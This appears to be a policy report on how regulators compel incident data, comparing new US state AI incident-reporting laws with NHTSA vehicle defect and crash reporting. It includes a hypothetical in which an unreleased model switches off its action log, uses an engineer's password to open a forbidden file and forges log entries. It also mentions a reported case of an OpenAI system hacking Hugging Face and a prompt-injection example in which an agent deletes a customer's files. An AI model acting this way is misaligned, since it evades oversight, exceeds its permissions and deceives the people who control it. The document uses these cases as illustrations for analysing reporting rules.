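# Compelling incident data from AI developers: regulators' powers and firms' responses

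## What regulators can compel and how a reporting duty works

Incident reporting means telling a public authority about harm, or a near miss, involving a firm's product. Carmakers, drug companies and airlines have had to do this for decades. In September 2025 California extended the requirement to companies that train the most capable AI models, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

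All of these rules address the fact that a firm usually sees a problem with its product before the regulator does, through a complaint to its call centre or a fault in its logs. The regulator learns only what the firm records, recognises as reportable and sends. A firm may fail at any of these steps through dishonesty, but also because it has no monitor in the right place or misreads an unclear definition in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, gives this gap in knowledge between industry and government as a main reason for building a reporting system for AI.

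California's statute, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places heavier duties on a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same thresholds. Internal deployment means a developer's own use of a model, including testing, before or without public release. SB 53, however, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that runs an unreleased model on its own servers has not deployed it under the statute, but the duty to report incidents still covers that model.

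### Four kinds of power

A standing reporting duty requires a firm to report every event of a defined kind without being asked. An information order requires one or more named firms to provide specified documents, data or answers. In an inspection, or audit, someone from outside the firm examines the raw logs, complaints and files from which the firm prepares its reports. A law can also give independent researchers access to a firm's systems or data.

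Section 30166 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which covers vehicle safety, provides three ways to obtain information. The Secretary of Transportation must require manufacturers to submit "early warning" data, such as claims over deaths and serious injuries. The Secretary may also order any person to answer specific questions under oath, and may send officers to copy records, enter factories and impound a vehicle involved in an accident for up to 72 hours.

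Of these powers, the standing duty is the one best placed to tell a regulator about a problem that nobody there suspected. Its reach stops at what the firm knows. The vehicle statute bars the Secretary from using the early warning rule to make a manufacturer keep or submit records of information it does not possess, so a carmaker cannot break that rule by failing to send data it never gathered. (A separate subsection does let the Secretary reasonably require record-keeping in order to check compliance.)

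An information order can obtain more detail, provided the regulator knows whom to ask and what to ask for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has two main kinds. A civil investigative demand can require written answers as well as existing documents. An order under section 6(b) of the agency's founding act can do the same for a broad study with no law enforcement purpose. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a firm that receives either can petition the Commission to limit or quash it, and if the firm still refuses to comply, the Commission has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Daily penalties for ignoring a 6(b) order start only after a notice of default and a thirty-day grace period. A firm that contests an order therefore gains time even when it loses. A firm may also answer but leave things out. *California sues OpenAI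 for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of doing this.

Inspection checks a firm's account against the material behind it. Illinois will apply a version of this to AI. From January 2028, large frontier developers must submit to a third-party audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. State officials can get the report itself on request. This is weaker than having a government inspector copy the logs. Vehicle law also has a weaker substitute for inspection. When a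 carmaker answers a request in a defect investigation, a senior official responsible for safety must certify that, to that official's knowledge, the answer contains no false statement or misleading omission.

Outside researchers are more numerous and more independent than the staff of firms or agencies. Bommasani and colleagues point out that thousands of people are willing to test AI models for risk, but that companies' terms of service often forbid it, and violators can face a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a legal protection for testing in the public interest. This would help researchers test models that the public can use, but it would reveal little about what unreleased models do on a developer's own servers unless the law also opened the firm's internal data.

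### The parts of a reporting duty

A standing reporting duty sets out what triggers a report, when it is due, what it must contain, who receives it, whether it is published, and the penalty for not complying. Changing any of these changes what the regulator learns.

Suppose a large frontier developer is testing an unreleased model on routine programming work. The task requires a file that the model has no permission to open. The model switches off the program that logs its actions, finds an engineer's password, opens the file, finishes the task, and fills the gap in the log with made-up entries. Nobody is hurt and nothing leaves the company, but the same password would have opened the store holding the model's weights, the trained numbers that make the model work and that a thief would want. On day 1, an engineer notices odd entries in the log. On day 15, the security team establishes that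 the model wrote them. On day 29, the company's lawyers conclude that the event is reportable.

Whether it is reportable depends on the trigger, the legal definition of the event that a firm must report. The EU AI Act's trigger is a "serious incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that its definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. Under that definition the developer would probably report nothing. California's trigger, the "critical safety incident", has four branches. Three require death, bodily injury or the harm from a realised catastrophe, so the theft of a model's weights falls outside the theft branch unless somebody gets hurt. The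 fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The forged log appears to fit that description, but it is reportable only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer judges the question of risk itself, at least at first, and two honest companies could reach different conclusions. Korean guidance for financial firms does not require that judgement. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), concern that an incident may occur is enough to require a report. Under that trigger, the odd entries on day 1 might have been reportable.

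A reporting deadline depends on how long the firm has and when the period starts, and the start can matter more. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but the Act's list of definitions does not include that word. On the invented timeline, the report is due on day 16 if discovery means the engineer's first suspicion, and on day 44 if it means the lawyers' conclusion. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. That puts the deadline at about day 18, even if the lawyers are still debating. Both states cut the time to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report on day 18 will contain less about causes than one on day 44, and both laws permit an amended report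 without requiring one.

California and New York require the same four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer could satisfy all four by writing that a model in internal use altered its activity log during a programming task. That would be true but would omit the password, the weights and the number of other sessions in which the model had tried the same thing. Other templates cover more. According to Sidhu and colleagues' comparison, the European Commission's form has separate fields for when an incident began, when it ended and when the firm detected it, and leaves firm conclusions on root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework covers how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted.

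Reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for developers and the public. New York uses an office inside its Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for the cost of running it. Illinois sends each report to both a state agency and the attorney general, who alone can sue over violations. A developer with a borderline case will presumably choose its words more carefully when a prosecutor will read them. American aviation takes the opposite approach, with NASA collecting confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator. Any recipient has to pay for staff who can follow up a two-line description of a forged log. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency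 billions of dollars over ten years.

Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. The forged log, for example, would appear only as part of a total. Developers therefore risk less by being candid, but outsiders who know of an incident cannot tell whether the firm reported it.

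The penalties for failing to report are small relative to the size of these companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the attorney general can seek it. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but its penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report. Punishing firms for the incident itself, rather than for failing to report it, discourages reporting because the report becomes evidence against them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* records that India's 2025 AI guidelines try to avoid this by attaching no threat of penalty to reports to a national incident database.

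### Why AI incidents are hard to define

The forged log is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the Basel II banking framework treats data on them as an input to risk management, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). AI has no settled practice, and definitions of an incident differ on whether near misses count. Including them is appealing when legislators want to prevent a catastrophe, since a duty triggered only by actual harm would come too late. But it could also bring in too many reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after review, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried the useful reports. However, a narrow first definition based on actual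 harm may produce almost no reports to show how to widen it.

Causes are also hard to determine. Suppose an AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker, follows them, and deletes a customer's files using permissions that the customer set too broadly. The model, the attacker and the customer all contributed. The evidence may be split among the developer, a cloud provider and the company whose application called the model, none of which sees the whole event.

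Many events of interest also happen inside the developer. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage and public submissions, and both require someone outside the developer to notice the incident. OpenAI's system at least had an outside victim when it hacked Hugging Face, the subject of ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026), whereas only the developer's own staff witnessed the forged log.

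### Why the number of reports is not the number of events

If two firms each have 100 events that meet the trigger, and one detects 90 of them while the other detects 30, their reports will differ even if both report everything they detect. The more watchful firm will report three times as many events, so its record will look worse.

The arithmetic behind this is a short product:

reports = events × share detected × share recognised as reportable × share sent

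A regulator sees only the left-hand side, the number of reports. Thirty reports could mean 30 events and perfect monitoring, or 300 events of which the firm caught one in ten. Small losses also compound, so a firm that manages 90% at each of the three steps reports about 73 events out of 100. Trends can mislead too. If the second firm buys better monitoring and starts to detect 60 events, its count doubles though nothing has become more dangerous. A regulator that ranked firms by their counts would therefore discourage them from looking for events.

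Nobody knows how large the gap is for AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Automated monitoring clearly misses a good deal, but the figure covers only incidents that somebody caught, and customers notice a broken cloud service far more readily than anyone notices an altered log. A legal duty does not close the gap by itself. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

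California's reporting section has no rule for counting incidents, so if the model forged its log in 40 separate sessions, the developer might file one report or 40.

An auditor with access to a firm's raw logs can estimate how many events went unreported. Suppose an auditor searches a random sample of the second firm's logs and finds 20 qualifying events, of which the firm had reported six. That suggests a reporting rate of about 30%, so the firm's 30 reports represent roughly 100 events. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is wide, from about 55 events to 250. If the auditor's search misses the same kinds of events as the firm's own monitor, the estimate will be too low.

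## Vehicle defects: early warning reports in the United States

The early warning duty for carmakers grew out of a tyre scandal. In August 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres, most of them on Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel away at speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, eventually linked 271 US deaths to the tyres. Ford had been replacing the same tyres in Saudi Arabia since 1999, and both companies had been receiving injury claims, but neither was required to tell NHTSA. An analyst at the insurer State Farm had also sent NHTSA 21 reports of tread failures in 1998, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000.

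Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act within three months of the recall. The Act required NHTSA to write an early warning rule, now Part 579 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and required manufacturers to report safety recalls they carry out abroad. The first quarterly reports under the rule covered July to September 2003.

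### How the rule works

NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress, explains that the full reporting duty applies to companies that make, import or sell at least 5,000 light vehicles a year in the United States. These companies report on vehicles up to about ten years old. Most smaller manufacturers report only when they receive a claim or notice of a death. The counts in the table below are broken down by model, model year and about two dozen components or conditions, such as steering, air bags or fire. A field report is an account of a fault written by the company's staff, a dealer or a fleet operator. The last column follows a list in NHTSA's reporting instructions.

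| Data | What NHTSA receives | Confidential by rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | A separate entry for each incident | No |
| Property damage claims | Counts | No |
| Consumer complaints | Counts | Yes |
| Warranty claims | Counts | Yes |
| Field reports | Counts, plus copies of those not from dealers | Yes |
| Production | Totals | Only for vehicles other than light ones |

Reports are due 60 days after the quarter ends, so a claim that a manufacturer receives on 1 January may not reach NHTSA until 30 May. NHTSA later issued a separate order for crashes of automated vehicles, with deadlines measured in days.

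A company has to report a death or injury only after it receives a written "claim" or "notice". A claim is a demand for compensation or other relief, and a notice is a document alleging or proving that a possible defect caused the harm. Phone calls do not count. There is a reasonable case for excluding oral reports, because a carmaker might otherwise have to report a casual remark about a crash that someone made to one of its sales staff. But the exclusion also meant that each company had to build a system for telling written cases from oral ones.

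### Honda's missing reports

In November 2014 Honda told NHTSA that it had left 1,729 deaths and injuries out of its reports over 11 years. It had reported 1,144 in that period, according to Insurance Journal's *Honda Admits Not Reporting U.S. Claims; Could Face Record Fine* (2014), so NHTSA had received about 40% of what it should have. Honda had a file on every missing case but had failed to recognise it as reportable or to send it.

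Klein (2014), in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, traced how a case typically went missing from Honda's reports to NHTSA. A customer phoned about a crash, and Honda's law department opened a file. There was no written claim yet, so the field for its date stayed blank. The customer later sent a letter, which made the case reportable, but nobody filled in the date. The software that collected cases for NHTSA skipped every file with that field blank. The staff who entered the data did not know this, and neither Honda's 2007 manual for them nor its 2011 revision explained it.

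A second fault was in the allegation codes. The law department used hundreds of its own, which the software translated into NHTSA's much shorter list. An entry for "lack of anti-lock brakes" went through, but one under the general heading "brakes" did not, because nobody had matched that heading to an NHTSA category. Blank dates and unmatched codes together accounted for 431 of the missing incidents.

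The other 1,298 came from Honda's reading of the words "notice received by a manufacturer". If a customer phoned about a crash and Honda's investigator then obtained a police report recording that an air bag had failed to open, Honda did not treat the police report as a notice. Honda (2014) explained to NHTSA that this was because its own employee had obtained the report. In a separate set of questions and answers, Honda said it had believed that the rule was about information from customers and their representatives. This reading is arguable as grammar, but it makes little sense for a rule meant to give early warning, since the cases a company investigates are likely to be among the more informative ones. Honda had reported 73% of what it was required to report on its own reading and 40% on the broader one, so its choice of definition accounted for far more of the missing reports than the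 software did.

Klein argued that none of this was deliberate concealment. The same blank dates appeared in files on pressure washers and rototillers, which the rule does not cover, and the missing vehicle cases were spread across models roughly in line with sales. This is decent evidence that nobody was hiding a particular defect. However, it comes from 396 of the files missed because of date and code problems, and it does little to explain why Honda chose the narrow reading. Honda had also assigned the audit to Klein's firm under an existing working relationship.

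A data-entry error does not explain the delay either, because a Honda employee noticed a problem with the date field in 2011 and thought it might affect the reports, but nobody followed this up. In December 2011 Honda sent NHTSA a list of deaths and injuries from Takata air bag inflators, which could rupture. NHTSA staff saw that some of these cases had never appeared in Honda's early warning reports, and phoned in January 2012 to ask why. Honda promised to look into it and report back, but never did. That March its law department told staff to enter all new injury claims as written ones, and applied the change only as far back as 1 January. This fixed most of the problem for future reports but left the older omissions uncorrected. Some people in the department knew that more needed doing. Klein could not establish why they did not do it, but suggested that each may have thought somebody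 else was handling it.

Honda commissioned the audit in September 2014, when the Takata recalls were under intense scrutiny, and previewed the results for NHTSA in October. NHTSA opened a formal investigation on 30 October, and its *Honda EWR Reporting* (2014) gives the missing Takata cases as the first reason. Honda had told NHTSA about the Takata ruptures that Klein found among the unreported cases, but through the separate air bag investigation.

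Honda settled at the end of December and paid $70 million in January 2015. Half was for failing to report deaths and injuries, or about $20,000 for each missing incident. The other half was for leaving out several kinds of warranty claim, including repairs that Honda had paid for as goodwill. Each half was the most that the law then allowed for a related series of violations, as the Department of Transportation pointed out when it asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million. Congress raised it to $105 million later that year. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Honda also had to supply the missing reports, conceded that its reading of "notice" was wrong, and accepted two outside audits over which it could claim neither privilege nor confidentiality. Although the order called for audits, Deloitte defined the later one as an "assessment" under the accounting profession's standards for consulting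 work. NHTSA closed the case in April 2016, noting in *Honda EWR Reporting* (2016) that the closure was not a finding on how well Honda had performed.

Fiat Chrysler's case in 2015 looks much like the first part of Honda's. NHTSA noticed a discrepancy in the company's data in July, and the company then found that it had significantly under-reported deaths and injuries. NHTSA attributed this to faults in the reporting system, including bad coding and a failure to account for changes in brand names. Fiat Chrysler agreed in December to pay $70 million. The main difference was that only about five months passed between NHTSA's question and the penalty, compared with almost three years for Honda, most likely because the agency kept pursuing the question after its experience with Honda.

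### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sent NHTSA thousands of reports on the cars that had its worst defect of the period, and some of those reports described the defect. In February 2014 GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position when a knee or a heavy key ring knocked it. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had accepted 114 death claims.

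In a 2008 training presentation, GM told staff to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". NHTSA made the presentation public in its May 2014 settlement with the company. GM presumably wanted to keep damaging sentences out of future lawsuits, but early warning reports also draw on internal documents, and softer words make a fault harder to find. NHTSA staff told auditors that some other manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire", which would have put the incident in the fire category.

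People inside GM knew about the problem with the switch early on. In a field report that reached NHTSA in March 2005, a GM employee described stalling on a highway after a knee hit the key holder, and concluded that a minor knock could easily shut off the engine. In 2006 the responsible engineer approved a stiffer switch without changing the part number, which later misled GM's own investigators about why newer cars behaved differently. People could know that a car might stall without knowing that its air bags would then fail, and for years GM treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers. But in a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly safety defect from about the spring of 2012 until February 2014. A requirement separate from the early warning rule gives a manufacturer five working days to notify NHTSA once it has determined that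 a safety defect exists. GM paid $35 million in 2014 for missing that deadline and forfeited $900 million in the 2015 agreement.

GM also missed the deadline when NHTSA ordered it to give a full account. The special order, sent in March 2014, contained 107 questions and required answers by 3 April. According to NHTSA, more than a third were still unanswered on that date. GM said it was waiting for the results of an investigation it had commissioned from an outside lawyer. NHTSA fined it $7,000 a day, then the maximum daily rate, which was too little to hurry a company of that size.

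### What NHTSA did with the data

The early warning system also failed at NHTSA, which received the reports. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined what the agency had held on the GM switch before the recall. It did not assess whether GM had disclosed everything. From 2003 to 2013, GM sent about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled. The codes on these reports did not reliably identify the defect. GM filed one description of the switch turning off under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical", and a service bulletin on the same fault under "Steering".

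The best evidence concerned a fatal crash of a Chevrolet Cobalt in Wisconsin. GM had coded the crash as involving none of the listed components. The papers behind the entry, which NHTSA received in 2007, included a report in which a state trooper wrote that the ignition had probably slipped to "accessory" and stopped the air bags from opening. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, but neither noted the link. That November a panel considered a proposal to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The proposal listed four deaths and 29 crashes. The panel declined, believing that the air bags had stayed shut because the drivers wore no seatbelts and the cars had left the road. NHTSA staff later told the auditors that this belief rested on a flawed understanding of how the air bags worked. The panel asked for the issue to be monitored, but the employee monitoring it left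 in 2008 and nobody took over.

In 2012 GM began saving most of its documents as .docx files, a format that NHTSA did not list as accepted and that its screening software could not read. Over the next year and a half, NHTSA received thirteen air bag reports that may have concerned the ignition switch. Its staff read one of them before the recall, and noticed only afterwards that the software had been skipping the rest.

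A more basic problem was that NHTSA ran several statistical tests on the counts without first working out what the results would look like if no vehicle had a defect. If a test covers 1,000 combinations of model and component, none of them defective, and flags 1% by chance, it will produce about ten false alarms. An analyst who does not expect them cannot tell a real signal from noise. Some of the staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics.

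NHTSA's checks on the reports were weaker still. The agency could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so, and the head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". The agency's requests for the documents behind the counts fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014. Staff attributed the drop to their workload. Officials already regarded one manufacturer, evidently Honda, as "conservative" in its reporting. In November 2004 they discovered that a maker of recreational vehicles was not filing required reports, but they did nothing until September 2014. That company blamed internal miscommunication and a software failure, much as Honda did.

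Progress after 2015 was slow. A follow-up by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had drawn up a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out. By 2023 the defects office had reorganised and modernised its data systems, but the Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) made 12 further recommendations.

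### Confidentiality

Since NHTSA missed so much, it matters whether outsiders could have examined the data. Manufacturers argued that warranty, complaint and field data would reveal their costs and quality problems to competitors, and NHTSA agreed to treat these categories as confidential business information. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. A court ruled in 2006 that NHTSA had not given the public a proper chance to comment on the decision, and the agency reissued it in 2007. Tyre makers went further, arguing that the TREAD Act itself exempted all early warning data from freedom of information requests. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2008.

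The manufacturers' worry is fair for warranty claims. It is weaker for field reports, because they contain technical detail that an outside engineer could use, and a company name and part description reveal little about costs. The Wisconsin trooper's report shows that public data can help outsiders identify defects. The trooper had searched the driver complaints that NHTSA publishes on its website, found five about Cobalt ignitions turning off, and connected them to the air bags seven years before the recall. The GM employee's 2005 field report would have helped, but it belonged to a confidential category.

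### What the rule requires now

NHTSA's 2023 report to Congress found that individual records, such as death and injury claims and copies of field reports, were among the most effective parts of the system. Counts of complaints and field reports were the least effective, and were also a heavy burden on manufacturers. The agency looks closely at only some of the individual records. In 2021 it asked manufacturers for further details on every fatal incident but on only 18% of those with non-fatal injuries.

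The report proposed 24 changes. Manufacturers would send death, injury and property damage claims monthly, cover vehicles up to 15 years old, and supply dealers' field reports individually instead of as counts. Every two months they would list the safety issues they were evaluating internally. That last change would go furthest, because it would show NHTSA what a company suspects before the company has decided whether there is a defect. NHTSA said it expected to propose the changes through rulemaking, but its 2025 notice describes the same categories of data as before, and NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* still gives a quarterly schedule.

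## Crashes of automated vehicles: NHTSA's standing order

In June 2021, NHTSA began requiring companies to report individual crashes of cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. It did so because a carmaker can change overnight how its cars steer and brake with a software update, and quarterly early warning counts are too slow and too coarse to track the effects.

The requirement, Standing General Order 2021-01, is legally an information order under Section 30166 of the vehicle safety statute, but in practice it works as a standing reporting duty. Using an order allowed NHTSA to start within weeks, without first writing a regulation. But the order expires, and it binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) puts the original number of companies at 108, including carmakers, electronics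 suppliers, ride-hailing firms and software companies. By May 2026 the number was 106.

### Which crashes companies must report

The order separates driver assistance from automated driving. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver has to watch the road throughout. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and so is the "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) system in its customers' cars, despite its name. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, use one.

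A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact to the end of the crash. Without the 30-second margin, a company could leave out a crash in which the system shut off, or an alarmed driver grabbed the wheel, just before impact. The margin also brings in crashes that the system did not cause. In one crash, a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

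The deadline then depends on the kind of system and the severity of the crash. These are the current rules, from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag opening, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 days |
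| Only lesser property damage | No report | 15th of the next month, with exceptions |

The exceptions in the last row mostly concern damage of $1,000 or less to a car that another vehicle hit.

The time limit for reporting starts when the company has "notice", which the order defines much more broadly than the early warning rule does. Notice can come from any source and in any form, including a phone call, a news story or data from the car, even if the company has not verified it. Honda's narrow reading of "notice" would not be valid under this definition.

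### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

Under the 2021 version of the order, a company had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update ten days after receiving notice, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that NHTSA added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes that year.

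NHTSA loosened the order from June 2025, though some people had expected the agency to repeal it after the change of administration that year, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency dropped the one-day deadline and gave companies five days to report serious crashes. Companies no longer had to send routine updates when they had learned nothing new, or monthly confirmations that they had no crashes to report. For crashes involving driver assistance, they no longer had to file a report solely because a vehicle was towed away.

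NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. The saving equals about six full-time employees across the whole industry. That is a modest gain for giving up the one-day report, since NHTSA says it wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and a wrecked car may have left the scene within five days. Some of the other cuts lose little information. For example, NHTSA had been receiving several reports of the same crash from different companies, and now needs only one unless the companies have different information.

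In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the order's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires the White House budget office to approve federal data collections. In March it asked to extend a current approval. By May it was asking for "reinstatement" of a previous one (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026), so the approval had apparently lapsed. Nobody has to respond to a federal data collection that lacks a valid approval, so a company could have had a defence for not reporting during any lapse.

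NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, most of them supportive, and left the order unchanged. It declined to collect mileage, require independent checks of the reports, or extend reporting to near misses, in each case partly because of the burden on companies. It also argued that checks would delay the reports, and that it could ask for mileage once it was investigating a particular company.

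Because the order does not cover near misses, a company need not report that its car ran a red light if no crash results. When NHTSA investigated whether FSD was breaking traffic laws, it had 62 complaints but only 14 reports under the order. The current version of the order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation, which could bind a whole class of companies without the agency having to serve each one.

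### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the order. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. The agency listed 123 reports.

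Tesla told NHTSA that the cause was a problem with its data collection and that it had since fixed the problem. The pattern of the reports partly supports this. Many arrived in a single batch, as they would if Tesla had repaired a fault and then cleared the backlog. Others arrived on a rolling basis, which is harder to explain by a single fault, although a slow review of old data could have the same result.

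Whether Tesla broke the order depends on where the failure occurred. If a faulty part in the car never transmitted the crash data, Tesla may have had no notice, so the reporting deadline would not have started. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to pick out the crash, Tesla had received the information, and the order's definition of notice does not require an employee to have read it. NHTSA is asking about both communication faults in the cars and failures of the "database query engines" that search the incoming data. It also understands that some of Tesla's data sources were "not identifying incidents as intended" and that Tesla later went back through the older data, which sounds more like a failure to pick out crashes in data Tesla had already received.

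The first version of NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it had learned of through consumer claims but had not reported. It also told Tesla that it could not normally redact the documents it handed over. On 10 October, NHTSA sent a replacement that dropped both demands and moved the due date from 6 to 21 November. The replacement is weaker in those two respects, but it does ask Tesla to name any data source for which its reporting may still be incomplete, and to explain why it had not reported one crash that killed four people. Asking a company to describe its process is still less direct than asking for a list of unreported crashes, and NHTSA gives no reason for the change in the letter.

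Most of the remaining questions are about why each report was late. For each one, Tesla must say when it first had notice of the crash and explain the delay in reporting it. It must also describe its process for finding reportable crashes since 2021, including every change and outage. NHTSA also wants Tesla to explain the sources it entered on its reports, which included "Data Privacy Request", presumably meaning that someone had asked Tesla for their own data, and "NTSB", the federal board that investigates serious accidents. In those cases Tesla seems to have learned that it had a crash to report only because somebody else asked about it.

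Another question is how Tesla handles crashes that a customer or a lawsuit alleges but its own data does not confirm. Under the order, an allegation is enough to give notice of a crash, a death or an injury, but it is not clear that an allegation is also enough to give notice that the system was engaged. Tesla could argue that it need not report a crash if its data shows that Autopilot was off, whatever the driver claims. That would be reasonable if the data were complete, but the audit exists because some of it was incomplete.

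Tesla sent what it called an initial response on 21 November. The audit still appears to be open, with no public finding on whether Tesla's explanation is right. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA counted each late report as a separate violation, fines for 123 reports would reach that limit after about 41 days.

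### Redacted narratives

The public cannot read much of Tesla's side of the audit. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its response secret "in perpetuity". It argued that they would show competitors how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents, and that hostile people could use them to smear its brand. The argument about competitors is plausible for the software but weaker for the process of finding reportable crashes, because knowing that process would not help a rival build a better car.

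Tesla makes similar claims about the crash reports themselves. The order allows a company to claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it wants withheld, and it must justify the claim in a separate letter. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow, but it publishes the reports with everything a company has claimed blacked out, so the claim takes effect before the agency has ruled on it.

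*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an analysis for the trade news site Electrek, found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla's crashes seem unlikely to involve trade secrets so much more often than its competitors' do. In 2025 Tesla opposed a Washington Post lawsuit seeking the withheld data, arguing that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its system performed. That concern justifies withholding the version more than it justifies withholding the whole narrative. Tesla does not redact everything. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable account of a Tesla robotaxi hitting a pothole in Dallas in September 2026.

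NHTSA receives the full text, but the redactions make it much harder for outsiders to spot what the regulator has missed, as the Wisconsin trooper did with GM's ignition switch. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted. Lambert has matched some reports to local news coverage using the fields that stay public, such as the city, vehicle and time. This can show that a crash in the news involved Autopilot or FSD, but not what the system did.

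### Cruise's incomplete reports

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported its most serious crash to NHTSA on time, but neither its one-day report nor its ten-day update mentioned that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

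More than 100 Cruise employees knew about it by the following morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff met several regulators that day and planned to play them the video of the crash without explaining it. The law firm concluded that a poor internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's staff knew what it showed but did not tell them.

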